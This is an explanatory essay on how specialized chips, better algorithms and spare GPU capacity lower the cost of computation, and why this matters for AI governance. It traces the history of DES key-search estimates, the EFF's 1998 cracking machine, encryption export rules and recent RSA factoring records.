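# Specialized hardware and the cost assumptions behind AI governance

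## What it means for a rule to depend on cost

Specialized hardware is computing equipment designed for one kind of calculation, or a few closely related kinds, which it performs faster and more cheaply than an ordinary computer. AI governance consists of the laws, export controls, company policies and risk assessments that governments and developers use to try to limit the harm AI might do. Many of its rules and estimates are sound only while some computation stays expensive, and specialized hardware is one of the things that can make that computation cheap.

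A cost assumption is the premise that a capability will stay too expensive for some group of actors. The same assumption can be true for lone criminals and false for governments, because a computation that no lone criminal could pay for may be a minor expense for an intelligence agency. The premise is often unstated. A rule for the largest AI projects makes sense only if smaller projects remain unable to produce anything dangerous, but the legislator who writes the rule does not usually say so.

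### The price of guessing a password

A careful website does not keep its users' passwords. It keeps a scrambled version of each, the product of a calculation that nobody knows how to run backwards. A thief who steals the file can still guess: scramble a candidate, compare the result with the stolen entry, try again. Nothing makes this impossible. What protects the user is the expense, which has a simple form:

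total cost = F + W × p

W is the amount of work, here the number of guesses. The unit cost, p, is the price of one more guess. F is the design cost, the one-off upfront expense of designing a chip and preparing to manufacture it. F is zero for a thief who uses computers already on sale.

Everything then depends on W and p. Four lower-case letters allow 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, which would take a person weeks to type but a machine making a million guesses a second less than half a second to try. Designers of password systems therefore increase the total work by asking for longer passwords and by repeating the scrambling thousands of times for each guess. Percival's *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (2009) takes a tenth of a second as a reasonable upper limit on the delay this should add to a login. A user barely notices that delay, but a thief faces it on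 every guess. Eight characters chosen at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard allow about 6.6 quadrillion combinations, and trying half of them at a tenth of a second each would keep one processor core busy for ten million years. If an hour of that core costs one cent (an illustrative price), the search would cost about $920 million.

As computers get faster, the website can raise the number of repetitions so that a login still takes a tenth of a second and the thief gains nothing. Percival wrote that this works "as long as attackers are limited to the same software implementations" as everyone else. That condition is a cost assumption, and whether it holds depends on what chips the attacker can get.

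### Kinds of chip

A general-purpose chip, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer, can run any program. Because of that flexibility, most of its area is used for things other than the calculation itself, such as fetching and decoding instructions. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is built for one kind of computation and is of little use for anything else. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between the two in cost and speed. Buyers can rewire its circuits after manufacture to suit a task, without having a new chip made.

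Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made to draw images, which requires many similar calculations done in parallel. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, and manufacturers now sell GPUs for data centers that mainly do AI work. An accelerator is any chip built mainly for that arithmetic, including these GPUs and narrower designs such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which is an ASIC. Google's chip is more specialized than these GPUs, but the difference is one of degree. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Nvidia's data-center GPUs have features for work unrelated to AI models, such as genomics, that Google's chip lacks.

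The more specialized a chip is, the larger the share of its cost that comes before it does any work. Engineers must specify the circuit, simulate it and check it for errors, and a factory must then make the photomasks, the stencils used to print the pattern onto silicon. According to IAPS, the design stage alone takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. Google took 27 months to go from the first generation of its chip to the second, and 15 months for each of the next two.

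### Four ways the total can fall

The most familiar way for p to fall is for chips to improve steadily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that AI chips' computing performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures are for peak performance on paper, and the gain on a given job may be larger or smaller. Still, anyone who relies on a cost assumption can plan for a trend like this. If a safeguard starts with a thousandfold margin and p falls at Epoch AI's average rate, the margin lasts about 17 years.

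A purpose-built chip lowers p in a different way. The number of guesses stays the same, but each one becomes far cheaper because the designer can fill the chip with many copies of the one circuit that guessing requires. Percival estimated that $18,000 of such circuitry would find the password described above, with its eight random characters and tenth of a second per guess, in a year on average. He called his figures very approximate. They assumed the chip technology of about 2002 and left out circuit boards, power supplies and electricity, which he thought could raise the cost tenfold. But even if the true cost were a hundred times his estimate, it would be $1.8 million, still far below $920 million.

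The $18,000 also leaves out the design cost, F, which is why this kind of fall can be sudden. Until someone pays F, nobody can buy the cheap guess, and an observer who watches the market sees only gradual general improvement. Once someone has paid it, p drops in a single step and stays down. Suppose F were $5 million. The first password would then cost a little over $5 million and each later one $18,000, for an average of $68,000 over a hundred passwords. A safeguard that nobody would break for one target may be well worth breaking for a hundred. The drop can be large. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, equates a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace.

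The buyer also doesn't have to announce the purchase. Percival found it hard to get accurate costs for password-cracking hardware because the few organizations able and willing to build it tended to be secretive. In 1998, a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 found a key for the US government's encryption standard in 56 hours, and the public learned of this because its builders wanted people to know.

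A better algorithm lowers W instead, by reaching the same result in fewer steps on whatever chips are available. Once published, it costs almost nothing to copy. In November 2026, for example, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found attacks that need less computation to break 1024-bit keys, an old size, for RSA, an encryption and signature scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure. AI algorithms also improve continually. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article on rules that use computing power as a trigger, cites research in which better algorithms for image classification and language models had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months.

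The last way is to move existing software to cheaper hardware that it was not written for. The hardware is already on sale and no new mathematics is needed, so F shrinks to the labor of rewriting a program. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used his company's AI model, Claude, to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running for the full ten days. The GPUs had been idle, and the result was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). If AI systems can do much of the rewriting, the labor cost that used to hold back such moves also falls.

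Because W and p are multiplied together, the gains from reducing each are multiplied too. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Combined with Epoch AI's 49% a year for chips, that would cut the cost of a fixed result nearly fourfold a year, and the thousandfold margin that lasted 17 years against better chips alone would last a little over five. This estimate is rough because different people measured the two trends in different ways, but the prices customers pay for AI have fallen faster still. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares what it cost at different dates to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and finds that the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. The paper attributes this to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. The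 formula leaves out those economic forces, such as a seller accepting a thinner profit, which lowers the buyer's p without any technical change.

### Training and inference

In AI, the work W takes two forms, training and inference. A modern AI model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to input. Training sets these parameters by running the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting them repeatedly. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Language models process and produce text in tokens, which are often parts of words, so the token is the natural unit of inference for these models.

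Answering one request takes far less computation than training the model did. But training happens once, and a popular service answers requests all day for millions of people. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a model's total inference compute can therefore exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) guessed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, whereas serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips.

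The developer pays for training, but someone who downloads a model's published parameters pays only for inference, so a high training cost is no obstacle to that person. An assumption about the cost of creating a capability can therefore remain true after an assumption about the cost of using it has failed.

### Why AI governance turned to computing power

Developers make AI systems out of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and governments have had little success restricting them afterwards. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties make them easier to govern. They are detectable in the quantities that matter, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia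 H100 chips, by the researchers' calculation, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply is also concentrated, because a handful of firms dominate design, fabrication and the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

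This matters mainly because compute is related to what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues wrote that it has been among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while GPU performance per dollar had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, so training at the frontier grew more expensive even as each operation grew cheaper. Regulators could therefore expect to find the most capable models at a few rich companies.

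*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts this expense as an advantage. Because training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialized hardware, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. Relying on the expense becomes a weakness if it goes away. Detection would suffer most directly, since a training run is conspicuous only because it needs so many chips and so much power, and a run that needed a hundredth of both would be much easier to miss. Both works acknowledge the problem. Sastry and colleagues list progress in hardware and algorithms among the limits of governing compute and recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. The law-journal article proposes using a compute threshold as a first filter, with a mechanism for updating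 it.

AI governance relies on assumptions about cost in three places. Training rules identify models by the computation or money used to train them, on the premise that a dangerous model requires a lot of both. Chip export rules are based on the premise that a country cut off from the best accelerators must pay far more for the same result. Some estimates of misuse assume that running a capable model at scale costs more than most wrongdoers can spend.

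## How a purpose-built machine ended confidence in the DES encryption standard

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of encrypting data, in 1977 to protect its sensitive but unclassified information. Banks and software companies adopted it too. By the end of 1997 it was in 747 products, between a third and half of the market, according to figures that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, quoted in July 1998. Critics had argued since 1975 that its keys were too short. Both sides agreed on how many possible keys there were but disagreed about what it would cost to try them.

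### Keys and exhaustive search

An encryption key is a secret number that controls how a message is scrambled and unscrambled. A DES key has 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In an exhaustive search, a codebreaker tries one key after another until the message decrypts into readable text. This takes about 36 quadrillion attempts on average, half the total. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

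Nobody had found a mathematical shortcut that worked better in practice than searching through the keys. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records a statement by the designer of DES that 17 person-years of analysis had turned up none. Without a shortcut, W was fixed at 36 quadrillion keys in the formula total cost = F + W × p. The two sides disagreed about the design cost, F, and the unit cost, p.

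### Twenty years of estimates

When the government published the proposed standard in March 1975, Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford University, first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week, as he recalled in *Foreword by Whitfield Diffie to Cracking DES* (1998). He and his colleague Martin Hellman refined the idea, and in their 1977 paper they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in a day.

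Diffie and Hellman had already presented these figures in August 1976 at a workshop held by the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), the agency responsible for DES. According to Meissner (1976), *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, the machine would need ten hours on average to find a key. Each key would cost about $5,000, which spreads the $20 million over some 4,000 keys. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

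The engineers at the workshop were less optimistic. They estimated that a machine able to try every key in about 20 hours would cost $72 million, thought nobody could finish it before 1990, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of success. The executive summary reported this conclusion, but much of the cost came from requiring a result within a day. The body of the report also describes a $4 million machine that would take nine years to try every key. The engineers were 70% certain it could be ready in 1979. McDonald, the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineer who suggested this machine, pointed out that the relevant technology was improving tenfold every four years. At that rate, a similar machine built eight years later would need only about a month.

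At a second workshop, in September 1976, one participant estimated that such a machine would cost $200 million and said it would never be built. Others claimed that the cost would fall by a factor of ten every five years. According to Branstad and colleagues, the general response was nonetheless that 56 bits were satisfactory, and the workshop concluded that the key was adequate "at present for business applications". The government planned for the standard to last 15 years, according to NIST (2004), and planned to review it every five years.

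Some of the critics' forecasts were too bold. A few years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems predicted that by 1985 a $500,000 machine could find a key every hour. No such machine appeared in public. Diffie thought the turning point came in 1993, when Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, completed a design for a key-search machine using the methods his company's parent already used to build telephone switches. The machine would cost about $1 million and find a key in three and a half hours on average. Wiener remarked that a director at the laboratory could have hidden the expense in his budget.

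Wiener never built his machine, but in January 1996 he, Diffie and five other experts published a report on how long keys should be. The report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), compared three kinds of hardware. It estimated that an ordinary PC costing about $2,000 could test some 30,000 DES keys a second, a $200 FPGA (a rewirable chip) 30 million, and a $10 purpose-built chip 200 million. A dollar therefore bought enough computing power to test about 15 keys a second on a PC, 150,000 on an FPGA and 20 million on a purpose-built chip.

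The report used these speeds to estimate how long different attackers would need to find a DES key. Someone with $10,000 to spend on FPGAs would need a year and a half. A company with $300,000 would need 19 days with FPGAs or three hours with purpose-built chips, and $10 million worth of purpose-built chips would take six minutes. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They acknowledged that purpose-built chips required a much larger engineering investment, but they assumed a price of $10 a chip, however small the order. This understated the cost of small machines, whose owners would have only a few chips over which to spread the design cost.

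### The government's figures

In June 1996 an unsigned four-page memo disputing these estimates circulated in Congress. Matt Blaze and Diffie heard that it came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The memo put the cost of developing a first machine at about $10 million and the typical price of a purpose-built chip at $1,000 instead of $10. It also argued that large machines run into physical limits, because each added chip gives off more heat and needs more connections, which slow the machine. For comparison, it cited a Cray supercomputer that cost $30 million and could search the DES keys in a little under 453 days.

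Blaze and Diffie replied in July that the $10 price came from a manufacturer's actual quote for Wiener's chip. The argument about connections applied to general-purpose supercomputers, whose processors constantly exchange data. In an exhaustive search, each chip works through its own range of keys without exchanging data with the others, so the chips could even be in different cities. Diffie had made much the same point at the 1976 workshop, where, according to Meissner's record, he explained that the design would not become more complex as the machine grew. The Cray was a poor and uneconomical choice for the job, and even so its result should not have reassured anyone who relied on DES.

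In January 1997 a student at the University of California, Berkeley used 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in a contest run by the security company RSA. That March, the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, used the speed of those workstations to estimate for a House subcommittee how long it would take to find longer keys. In *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*, Crowell (1997) reported that the workstations had tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, he said, they would need an average of 41 years to find a 56-bit key, 11,000 years for a 64-bit key, and 13 trillion times the age of the universe for a 128-bit key.

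Crowell wanted to show that the police could not depend on exhaustive search. The administration instead favored key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority. His argument holds for 128-bit keys, since even a machine thousands of times faster would need billions of times the age of the universe to search them. His arithmetic for 56-bit keys was also correct, but it showed only how long a student's borrowed workstations would take and gave little indication of what a determined codebreaker would have to spend.

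RSA had also offered a prize in 1997 for cracking a message encrypted with DES itself. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet claimed it in June, after searching 25% of the keys in five months. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of its book about the project, reprints parts of a closed House hearing on June 26 at which Crowell discussed the result. He said that it had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key. The second figure was about 100 times too high, because eight more bits multiply the work by 256, which turns 96 days into 67 years. His March testimony also gives 7,000 years for a 64-bit key, but that estimate is for 250 workstations that find the key after a third of the search, so he had apparently applied it to the network of 78,000 computers.

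At the same hearing, FBI director Louis Freeh asked how many years he would need to decrypt a message if someone gave him $3 million for a Cray. Crowell again answered 7,000 years, for 64-bit encryption. The committee was considering a bill to end export controls on encryption. According to EFF, after this testimony it replaced the bill's text with one meant to have the opposite effect.

In March 1998, the Justice Department was still using the 1997 contest to gauge how hard DES was to break. Litt (1998), in *Privacy in a Digital Age*, told a Senate subcommittee on March 17 that decrypting a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers more than four months, and that the FBI lacked such resources. By then, volunteers had won a second DES contest in 39 days, even though they were unlucky and had to search 85% of the keys.

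### The machine

EFF had begun looking into the problem in 1997 because officials' estimates were so far from those of cryptographers. EFF wrote that Wiener's published design should have settled the matter, but companies kept installing DES and members of Congress kept accepting official assurances about it. EFF decided that only a physical machine would convince some people.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation built a DES-cracking machine in less than a year with two companies, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies. *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, a page from Rambus, which later bought Cryptography Research, puts the whole budget at under $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design. More than 37,000 search units working in parallel tested over 92 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine won an RSA contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours.

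The EFF machine found the key at 5:10 pm on Wednesday, July 15, according to O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998), an announcement by the publisher of EFF's book. EFF's web page *Cracking DES* gives the date as "Wednesday, July 17", but July 17 was a Friday, when EFF announced the result.

Crowell's 100 billion keys an hour come to about 28 million a second, so the machine was about 3,300 times as fast as the 250 workstations. Each of its search units was only about 22 times as fast as one workstation, but it had about 150 times as many units as there were workstations. In 56 hours the machine tested roughly 18.5 quadrillion keys, a quarter of the total, so it found the key sooner than average. The average search would have taken about four and a half days, which is the fair comparison with Crowell's 41 years.

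Elsewhere in his statement, Crowell priced 7.4 million workstations at $15 billion, or about $2,000 each. At that price, 250 workstations would have cost $500,000, twice the budget of EFF's machine. Matching the machine would have taken about 830,000 workstations, at a cost of some $1.7 billion. The specialization gain, meaning how many times cheaper purpose-built hardware does a job than the hardware used before, was therefore at least 6,600. These figures are approximate, partly because the 40-bit contest used a different cipher from DES, though Blaze and colleagues judged that searching different ciphers takes broadly comparable effort.

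Because the work can be divided evenly among machines, twice as much equipment finds a key in half the time. The last column below uses this to compare all the estimates by the cost, in the dollars of each period, of enough equipment to find one DES key a day on average.

| Estimate or result | Equipment cost | Average time per key | Cost scaled to one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie's first estimate, 1975 | $650 million | 1 week | $4.6 billion |
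| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours | $8.3 million |
| Government workshop, 1976 (Meissner) | $72 million | 10 hours | $30 million |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $150,000 |
| Blaze and colleagues, FPGAs, 1996 | $300,000 | 19 days | $5.7 million |
| Blaze and colleagues, purpose-built chips, 1996 | $300,000 | 3 hours | $38,000 |
| Memo attributed to the NSA, Cray, 1996 | $30 million | about 226 days | $6.8 billion |
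| Crowell, 250 workstations, 1997 | $500,000 | 41 years | $7.5 billion |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | under $250,000 | 4.5 days | under $1.1 million |

(The time for the Cray assumes that 453 days was the time to try every key, and Diffie's week is treated as an average.)

### Where the estimates went wrong

Both figures from the government's side in the 1990s were higher than Diffie's first rough guess in 1975, even though chips had improved for more than twenty years. This was mainly because they were prices for general-purpose machines, which were the wrong kind for the job.

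The contests made this mistake easier. Volunteers used ordinary computers, which were inefficient at the job, because they already had them and could lend them for free. Their results showed that DES could be broken, but the huge number of machines involved made it look as if only a huge effort could break it. Diffie observed that although borrowed computers were fine for winning a contest, they were poorly suited to reading other people's messages, because a spy needs equipment that can be kept out of sight. Anyone who judged the danger by the contests was therefore judging it by a method that a serious attacker would not choose.

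The memo's objection about connections and heat relied on limits that apply to a general-purpose supercomputer, but a DES key search needs no communication between processors. Heat limits how many chips fit in one cabinet, but the owner can buy more cabinets.

The memo's argument about design cost was stronger. It was right that an estimate has to include the cost of developing the first machine, which Blaze and colleagues had left out of their figures for small buyers. For its speed, EFF's machine cost about 30 times as much as their table implied for purpose-built chips, and nearly eight times as much as Wiener's design. Most of EFF's money went on design, a cost that a bigger buyer could have spread over many more chips. But the memo's figure of $10 million was at least 40 times what EFF spent on the entire project. EFF had found engineers who already knew how to make custom chips cheaply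 in batches of a few thousand, and it was willing to wait several days for a key.

The cryptographers' most optimistic figure was too low by a factor of 30, while Crowell's implied cost was too high by a factor of more than 6,000. A reader who believed the cryptographers would still have correctly concluded that a modest company could afford to break DES.

EFF concluded that the officials had been "either lying or incompetent", and the record does not show which. The NSA had very likely considered purpose-built chips, since Wiener's design had been public for nearly four years when Crowell testified in March 1997, and if the agency wrote the 1996 memo, it had already argued about the price of such chips. Freeh may have known much less. For the $3 million he mentioned, the FBI could have bought twelve machines like EFF's, even paying the full design cost each time, and found a DES key in about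 nine hours on average.

No one outside the intelligence agencies knows whether EFF's machine was the first. EFF called it the first unclassified one. It used ordinary ideas that had circulated for years, and EFF thought someone could have built a slower or more expensive version five or ten years earlier. The engineers of 1976 may have been right that no such machine would exist before 1990, but the public evidence shows only that none had been announced.

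### The export rules

The dispute mattered in practice because the government used export rules to limit the strength of encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history written for Congress, the State Department for years generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and some others. Most companies did not want to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the limit also affected what Americans could buy.

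At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration raised the export limit to 56 bits for two years, but only for companies that agreed to develop key recovery. Official claims about the strength of DES made this offer more attractive, because if a 56-bit key would take decades to find, an exporter lost little security by accepting the limit.

On September 16, 1998, two months after the machine's success, the administration relaxed its export rules. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced that companies could export 56-bit products to almost every country after a single technical review, without committing to key recovery. They could also export stronger encryption to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies and, in about 45 countries, to insurers, health organizations and online merchants. Regulations followed at the end of December.

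Apart from the timing, the evidence suggests that the machine did not cause the policy change. The White House credited several months of talks with industry, law enforcement and privacy groups, which Vice President Al Gore had requested in March. That same month, more than 100 companies and organizations formed a lobbying coalition against export controls. A decision was also due because the two-year arrangement for 56-bit products was about to expire. In the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, described the new policy as making that arrangement permanent. None of the officials who spoke mentioned the machine. The policy would also have been a strange response to the machine, since the keys it cleared for general export were the same length as those EFF had just shown to be weak.

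The machine probably had more influence on the change in policy a year later. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) promised to open most of the world market to strong encryption, and the rules that took effect in January 2000 allowed keys of any length after a technical review, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service reports that industry groups had welcomed the 1998 policy but argued that it did not go far enough, because 56-bit encryption had been broken. EFF's machine was their strongest evidence of this.

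They also argued that the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. A study in June 1999 had found more than 800 foreign encryption products, at least 167 of them strong. A House bill to loosen the rules had 257 cosponsors, a majority of the chamber. The White House cited growing worldwide demand for strong encryption as a reason for the change and, as in 1998, did not mention the machine. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) calls the new rules the product of "a protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. The machine helped the industry's side, which was already winning, and the rules would probably have been relaxed without it.

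The Congressional Research Service confused EFF's July 1998 result with a later one. In January 1999, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together won another RSA contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the key. If the machine was running at its July speed, it was doing more than a third of the work. The Research Service told legislators that in July 1998 an EFF group had broken a 56-bit key with a network of nearly 100,000 PCs for under $250,000. This account left out the purpose-built chips that made the cost so low.

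### The end of DES

NIST began planning to replace DES before anyone had publicly found a DES key. When it renewed the standard in 1993, it said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. It began work on a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), on January 2, 1997, eighteen months before EFF's result, so EFF's machine cannot have been the reason the government decided to replace DES.

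EFF's machine changed NIST's interim advice on DES, and the evidence that it did so is unusually good. When volunteers found the first DES key in 1997, NIST advised federal agencies that DES, properly used, was still secure enough for many applications. After EFF's machine found one in 1998, NIST (1999) wrote that it "can no longer support the use of the DES for many applications", and cited the machine's price of $250,000 and its time of 56 hours. Both searches found a single key after covering about a quarter of the possibilities, but the first took tens of thousands of computers several months, while the second took one inexpensive machine less than three days.

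NIST made the new advice official in November 1999. *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) restricted ordinary DES to existing systems and told agencies to use Triple DES, which applies the algorithm three times with different keys. NIST cited "a recent hardware based DES key exhaustion attack" as the reason it could no longer support ordinary DES for many uses. Triple DES was ready because the financial industry had already developed it with NIST's help. Without it, NIST would have had little to recommend, since it did not expect AES until 2001 and warned that confidence in a new encryption method takes a long time to establish.

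NIST did not propose withdrawing DES until July 2004, and the Secretary of Commerce approved the withdrawal in May 2005, nearly seven years after EFF's machine found its key. Diffie had expected a delay because so many organizations had invested in DES equipment that even proof of its weakness would not persuade them to abandon it quickly. A new standard could not protect old messages, since anyone who had recorded DES traffic in the previous two decades could now take their time searching for the keys.

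## Factoring, hashing and mining: three other ways that costs fell

As far as the public knew, the cost assumption behind DES held until somebody paid to design a chip, and then it failed all at once. Other computations became cheap in other ways. GPUs of the kind that companies buy for AI became a threat to RSA encryption before the purpose-built machines that cryptographers had long expected. The cost of attacking SHA-1, a function used in digital signatures, fell at roughly the rate that a forecast had predicted. Bitcoin miners repeatedly paid for purpose-built chips, and designers of other systems responded by looking for calculations that such chips could not do much more cheaply than general-purpose hardware could.

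### Factoring machines on paper

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors this number into the two primes can work out the private key. The best known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. Most of its work is sieving, a stage that collects a very large amount of data, which a later stage combines in one very large matrix. Longer numbers are harder to factor, but the work grows far more slowly with length than it does for DES, where each added key bit doubles it. Going from an 896-bit RSA number to a 1024-bit one multiplies the work by about 30.

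In 1999 Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, proposed a sieving machine called TWINKLE that would use light-emitting diodes instead of ordinary circuits for the central step. He thought the device might cost as little as $5,000 in bulk and would increase the size of numbers that could be factored by 100 to 200 bits, enough to endanger the 512-bit keys that then protected most online commerce. A year later he and Arjen Lenstra estimated that factoring a 768-bit number would take 5,000 TWINKLE devices, 80,000 ordinary PCs and about nine months. TWINKLE lowered the cost of only one step, and even at $1,000 apiece, the PCs needed for the rest of the attack would have cost about three times as much as the devices.

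Shamir's next design, TWIRL, was more alarming. He published it with Eran Tromer in 2003, and it used conventional silicon. They estimated that a $10,000 device could do the sieving for a 512-bit key in under ten minutes, and that $10 million worth of hardware could do it for a 1024-bit key in under a year. Earlier predictions for 1024 bits were in the trillions of dollars. The $10 million excluded the design cost, and they had analyzed the components but not built any.

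Experts disagreed about paper designs like these. Daniel Bernstein argued that special circuits would let an attacker factor numbers with three times as many digits for the same money. Lenstra, Shamir, Tromer and Jim Tomlinson replied that the true figure was 1.17. A factor of 1.17 would require only a minor adjustment to key lengths, while a factor of 3 would make most keys then in use insecure, and no machine existed that could settle the question. In *Circuits for integer factorization*, Bernstein keeps an index of notes on the subject, with one heading that reads "3 versus 1.17" and another for an explanation of what he considers their most serious error.

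There is still no public record of anyone building TWINKLE or TWIRL. The closest thing is probably an experiment by a group at Fujitsu, which *Integer Factoring Records* lists as the first number field sieve factorization to use special hardware. It factored a 128-digit number, but software had already factored a 155-digit number in 1999. The lack of a public machine may be partly technical. Unlike a DES search, sieving needs a lot of memory and constant traffic across the chip, so a small prototype would have proved little about a full machine. There was also less reason to build one in public, since by 2003 few people doubted that key lengths mattered.

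The designs still influenced policy on key lengths. Within months of the TWIRL paper, RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold the system, advised users to rely on 1024-bit keys only until 2010. NIST stopped federal agencies from making new signatures with them after 2013. These institutions acted on an estimate alone, whereas officials had discounted Wiener's paper design for a DES machine. *Cracking 1024 bit RSA keys*, a 2008 post on a Harvard blog, drew the opposite conclusion from Shamir and Tromer's work on the cost of breaking 1024-bit keys, and called the problem a benchmark for the next hundred years of computing.

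### The GPUs that were already there

For years, researchers set the public factoring records on ordinary processors. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the 829-bit record of February 2020 took about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. Sieving took 2,450 of them. The team spread the job over tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, told SciTechDaily that researchers need such records regularly to keep key-size recommendations up to date, but the next one came six and a half years later.

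On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and announced it by posting one of the primes on X. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently not used AI, but the technical account Lu published six days later corrects this. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary by kjfriedo, Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the computation. Lu used the same mathematics as in 2020 and started from the same open-source program.

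The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, 3,813 of them for sieving, and Lu valued it at roughly $414,000. The main run lasted two weeks. Later that month Stephen Weis set the 896-bit record mentioned earlier. On his page, *RSA-896* (2026), he credits the record to himself "with Claude". According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial website that tracks these records, he used up to 2,048 GPUs. At Lu's price of about $84 per GPU-day, Weis's 30 GPU-years would be worth about $920,000. In November Lu factored another challenge number, which at 895 bits was one bit short of the record.

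Between December 2009 and February 2020 the public record had risen by 61 bits. In September 2026 it rose by 67.

Lu's saving per unit of work was much smaller than the one from specialized hardware in the DES case. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as its predecessor, which would be 8,100 core-years. On that estimate, one of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 processor cores, but GPUs cost far more than cores. If an hour on one core costs a cent, 8,100 core-years come to $710,000, less than twice what Lu's run was worth. At five cents the figure is $3.6 million, nearly nine times as much as the run was worth. Lu estimates that he made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. All three savings are far below the factor of at least 6,600 that separated EFF's DES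 machine from a network of workstations.

The bigger change was that more hardware was available and it took less work to use. AI companies had bought GPUs by the tens of thousands for their own purposes, and some sat idle at any given moment. Lu ran his job on spare capacity that Cognition could not use for anything else. Assuming, for illustration, one kilowatt per GPU including cooling and eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $9,400, or around 2% of the computation's market value. Such a job therefore costs far less for a company that already owns idle machines than for one that has to rent them.

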